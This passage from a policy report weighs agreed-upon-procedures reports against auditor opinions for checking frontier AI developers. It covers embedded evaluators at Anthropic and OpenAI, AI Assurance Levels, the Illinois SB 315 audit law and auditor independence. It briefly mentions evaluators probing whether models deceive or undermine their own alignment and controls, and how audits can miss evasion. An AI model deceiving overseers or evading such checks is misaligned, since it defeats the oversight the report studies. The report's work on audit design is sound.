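| Update the board quarterly on reports of noncompliance | Whether a dated record exists for each quarter | Whether Anthropic responded proportionately |
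| Brief the Trust regularly | The number and dates of briefings | Whether the briefings covered the right things |

The 30-day deadline starts only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a company could always meet it by being slow to decide. "Regularly" has no fixed meaning, so the parties would have to agree on an interval before a practitioner could report an exception.

Factual checks can still matter a lot for safety. Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A practitioner could have caught this early by listing every route to the models and inspecting the filter settings for each. But the practitioner would have missed it if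 the parties had listed only the public products, and an expert would still have had to judge how dangerous the gap was.

Version 3 also made the policy's central safety questions harder to check in this way. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each level of capability. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make to show that its systems are safe. This may be safer, since lists of controls can quickly go out of date, but an AUP practitioner can't report whether an argument is convincing.

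### Embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged in September that these evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", among other things. They could therefore review compliance, but most of the work announced so far is much broader.

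Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. A Ukrainian-language article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes more of the terms. The team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

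METR faced broader restrictions on its first major report from inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which of them depended on redacted evidence. The restrictions may have been broader because the work began in August, before the October announcement.

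That assessment is a good example of open-ended inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

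If Anthropic and an AUP practitioner had agreed on the data and formula in advance, the practitioner would have reported 1.9. But readers wouldn't have learned how much that figure depended on the method unless the parties had also asked for results from alternative methods. No fixed procedure would have produced the 80% figure, because it was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls. Apollo can publicly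 explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Both pilots have a defined subject, but they aren't AUP engagements because the assessors can follow up on what they find and give their own view of it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

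Control over publication is a problem for all of this work. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information labs want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. This would probably be less of a problem for AUP reports on governance, because they cover facts such as the date of a board briefing, which are rarely trade secrets.

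Independence is another concern. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. METR took no payment for its assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that many METR staff would fail the independence test for accountants, and quotes METR's disclosure that some have strong social ties to AI company employees.

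Embedded evaluators and AUP practitioners could work well together. An embedded evaluator who discovered an unfiltered route to a model could suggest a procedure for checking that every route is filtered, and a practitioner could repeat it every year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so future standards could include this collaboration.

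### AUP reports already on sale

Accounting firms have started to sell AUP reports on AI, but the known examples, such as Sensiba's reports on model accuracy and training records, concern ordinary products. No firm seems to advertise an AUP report on a frontier safety framework, probably because there is little demand. Only a few companies have such frameworks, and a customer choosing software has little reason to ask whether a board briefing took place. The procedural review that Anthropic has promised would be an obvious first engagement.

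## AI Assurance Levels and the Illinois audit law, which ask for an auditor's conclusion

Some plans for outside review require an auditor's conclusion, which an AUP practitioner can't give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that end in an overall conclusion about a developer's safety and security. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to have their compliance audited every year from 2028. AUP work could contribute to both kinds of audit, but probably couldn't replace either.

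### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to evaluate developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The 48 authors include Homewood, who led the 2025 proposal for compliance reviews, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could sell such audits. The paper doesn't appear to discuss AUP engagements, so the comparison with them is this report's.

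They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an auditor has in the conclusion:

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weeks to a few months | Several months | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | A partial view inside key systems, plus logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Everything inside the models, and any process or decision | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and unannounced visits |
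| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of what the company says | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has a completely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography |
| Very rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

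An auditor at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but could easily miss deliberate fraud. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for situations where even a very suspicious party has to believe the result, such as an agreement between the US and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, mainly because it was already achievable. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of it. But an AAL-1 auditor examines one system and learns little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, whose systems are likely to pose the greatest risks. One possible definition of this group is companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In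 January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 looked infeasible.

The AAL terms don't match accounting terms very well. Brundage and colleagues equate reasonable assurance with AAL-2, but accountants choose the level of assurance separately from the scope of the work, so they could give reasonable assurance that a company followed a single policy. On the AAL scale, confidence and scope mostly rise together, so a well-supported opinion on one policy doesn't clearly fit any level. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

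### Whether an AUP report fits on the scale

An AUP report has no AAL, because the levels describe confidence in a conclusion and the report doesn't contain one. But an AUP practitioner could have very deep access, so the report shouldn't be thought of as "AAL-0". For example, the practitioner might provide strong evidence on one important point by comparing tamper-evident computing logs with the developer's list of training runs and reporting any run missing from the list.

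AUP findings could also support an AAL conclusion. In one sample conclusion at AAL-2, the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". If the release gate consists of three dated approvals, an AUP practitioner could report whether each one came before the release. The sample conclusion at AAL-1 is further from AUP work. In it, the auditor found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, and the strength of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly and skilfully the auditor looked.

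### Fixed checks or the auditor's own criteria

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should choose their own methods and criteria, and should be able to change the scope when something unexpected turns up. One reason is the danger of what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier internal model.
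- The developer changes the system's settings after the tests.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but a thief could still steal the underlying model.

They also warn that auditors can easily focus on what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. This is a serious problem for agreed-upon procedures, because the easiest procedures to write concern dates and signatures, and the practitioner can't add other procedures without agreement. A developer that knows the list of procedures can also concentrate on passing them.

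Brundage and colleagues warn that too much flexibility could let companies shop for lenient auditors and let auditors cut corners. They want auditors to document their work well enough for others to reproduce it. They also suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. Such a plan resembles an AUP engagement letter, except that the auditor writes it and can go beyond it.

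They suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Nobody seems to know yet how high that rate would be for frontier AI. It should be high for findings from agreed-upon procedures, which are designed to produce consistent findings.

I think the case for letting auditors choose what to investigate is strongest when they first look at a developer and nobody knows where the problems are. Fixed checks are better for establishing whether a known safeguard is still in place a year later, or whether one developer keeps better records than another. A sensible audit might run the same core checks on every developer and reserve much of the budget for whatever the auditor thinks is worth pursuing. The evidence for this is mostly analogies with other industries. Auditors also may not use that freedom. Brundage and colleagues note that US inspectors have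 repeatedly criticised financial auditors, who are free to investigate further, for box-ticking.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires audits, while the comparable laws in California and New York don't, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

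The audit provision, section 10(d), has the same final wording as in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version, which the Senate sent to the House. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendments and a House vote of 110–0.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations, but the text limits it to section 10. That leaves out the separate sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers. Under section 10, a developer must:

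- publish a safety framework covering ten topics, comply with it and review it every year
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

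*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. This is broadly right, since the audit is mainly a compliance review. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which takes more judgement than checking whether it kept each commitment.

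The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request access to the report, but the developer can still redact it to protect interests such as trade secrets and cybersecurity.

### Why an AUP report would probably fall short

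Most of the required contents go beyond what an AUP practitioner can provide:

| What the report must contain | How this compares with AUP rules |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer "has substantially complied" | This calls for a conclusion, which an AUP report can't give |
| Material deviations, with an explanation and rationale | The practitioner could report exceptions and the developer's explanations, but wouldn't judge which exceptions were material |
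| Recommendations, if there are material deviations | The practitioner would have to keep these clearly separate from the AUP report |
| A "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" | The practitioner could check that someone holds the post, but not judge whether that person has enough power |
| Who did the work, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the information reviewed | The practitioner could include all of this |
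| The lead auditor's signature "certifying the results" | The practitioner signs the report, but the IAASB warns that "we certify" implies an assurance opinion |

As a workaround, the parties could define "substantially complied" in the report as no more than two exceptions in 40 checks, so that the practitioner would only have to count exceptions. But the developer would then be helping to define its own legal compliance, and the Illinois attorney general, who enforces the Act, might not accept the definition. The practitioner would also have to state that the work was not an assurance engagement, which is hard to reconcile with an "independent audit of compliance".

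All this is an inference from comparing the Act with the AUP standards. The audit provision doesn't mention AUP engagements, and nobody has yet had to produce a report under it.

Section 10(d) doesn't specify a level of assurance either. The negative wording of a limited assurance report may not be enough to describe "whether" the developer complied, so reasonable assurance seems safer for an auditor.

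The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar requirement for very large online platforms and search engines. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The European Commission's detailed rules appear to call for reasonable assurance. An AUP report alone would not satisfy the EU law either, and the reason is clearer than in Illinois because the EU law explicitly requires an opinion.

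### The objection that no audit standards exist

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't define the phrase. US accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which would be a poor fit for a safety framework. A broader reading could include the AICPA's attestation standards, which cover many other subjects. A developer might then argue that an AUP report qualifies, because the AICPA classes AUP work as attestation. But the report would still have to include everything the Act requires.

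Industry groups argued that suitable standards don't exist. Bos (2026), testifying for the trade association NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, told a House committee that there were no recognised certification standards, licences or oversight for AI safety auditors. "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist," Bos wrote, warning of penalties of up to $3 million, which is the maximum for repeat violations (the maximum for a first violation is $1 million). NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least to study its feasibility first. Some of the testimony attacked terms, such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk", that weren't in the bill the House had received.

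CCIA, another trade association, made much the same case to the governor in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It preferred Virginia's approach, which was to order a study of whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license the reviewers. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a representative of TechNet, a third group, who objected to making private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The article also quotes John Curran, a Republican senator who saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Later amendments clarified who could conduct the audits, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

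These groups have an interest in lighter rules, but they are partly right. General rules exist, including the AICPA's standard for examinations, and section 10 and the developer's framework provide some criteria, but detail specific to frontier AI is missing. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support audits, also acknowledge that the existing criteria for auditing frontier developers are neither detailed enough nor accepted by everyone. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, but section 10(d) doesn't create a license for them.

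The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage standards and expertise to develop. That is plausible, but demand for audits could also produce many bad ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials. Without similar measures, the first Illinois reports could vary greatly in quality.

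### Who pays the auditor

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results. But section 10(d) doesn't expressly limit how much other work the auditor can do for the developer, or stop the developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

Brundage and colleagues consider it a serious weakness of audits in general that the audited company pays the auditor. Their main example is the energy company Enron, which before its collapse paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. They want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client. Other fields often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, though this may be impractical when there are so few frontier developers. Insurers, business customers, an industry levy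 or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, but at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

They cite one of the few experiments on the question, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. In India, the researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. The rechecks were possible because a second person can measure the same pollution. Most AUP findings can also be rechecked, but it would be much harder to show that an auditor's opinion on "substantial" compliance was dishonest.

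### Agreed procedures as a first step or a component

An Illinois auditor could use AUP-style checks for the factual parts of section 10. For each framework change the developer treated as material, the auditor could compare the dates of the change and its publication. The auditor could also check whether each transparency report contains the items the law requires and appeared by the day of the model's release. A shared list of such checks would partly answer TechNet's complaint about subjectivity. The auditor would still have to judge whether the developer had wrongly treated some changes as immaterial.

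Strictly speaking, these would be audit procedures, not an AUP engagement, because the auditor would be responsible for deciding whether they were sufficient. The auditor could still publish the individual results in an annex so readers could see the exceptions behind the overall conclusion.

A separate AUP engagement would be most useful in 2027, as a rehearsal before the audits begin. A developer could find out which records are missing and which commitments are too vague to check. It could also publish the report for readers in California and New York, which don't require an audit. From 2029, the Illinois agency that administers the Act must report every year and can recommend changes to the law, so it could use the early results to propose a standard list of checks.

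Developers would be taking a risk by assuming that AUP reports will eventually be enough. The Act allows developers to comply with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits that are "substantially equivalent" or stricter. A federal law that required only AUP reports probably wouldn't qualify.
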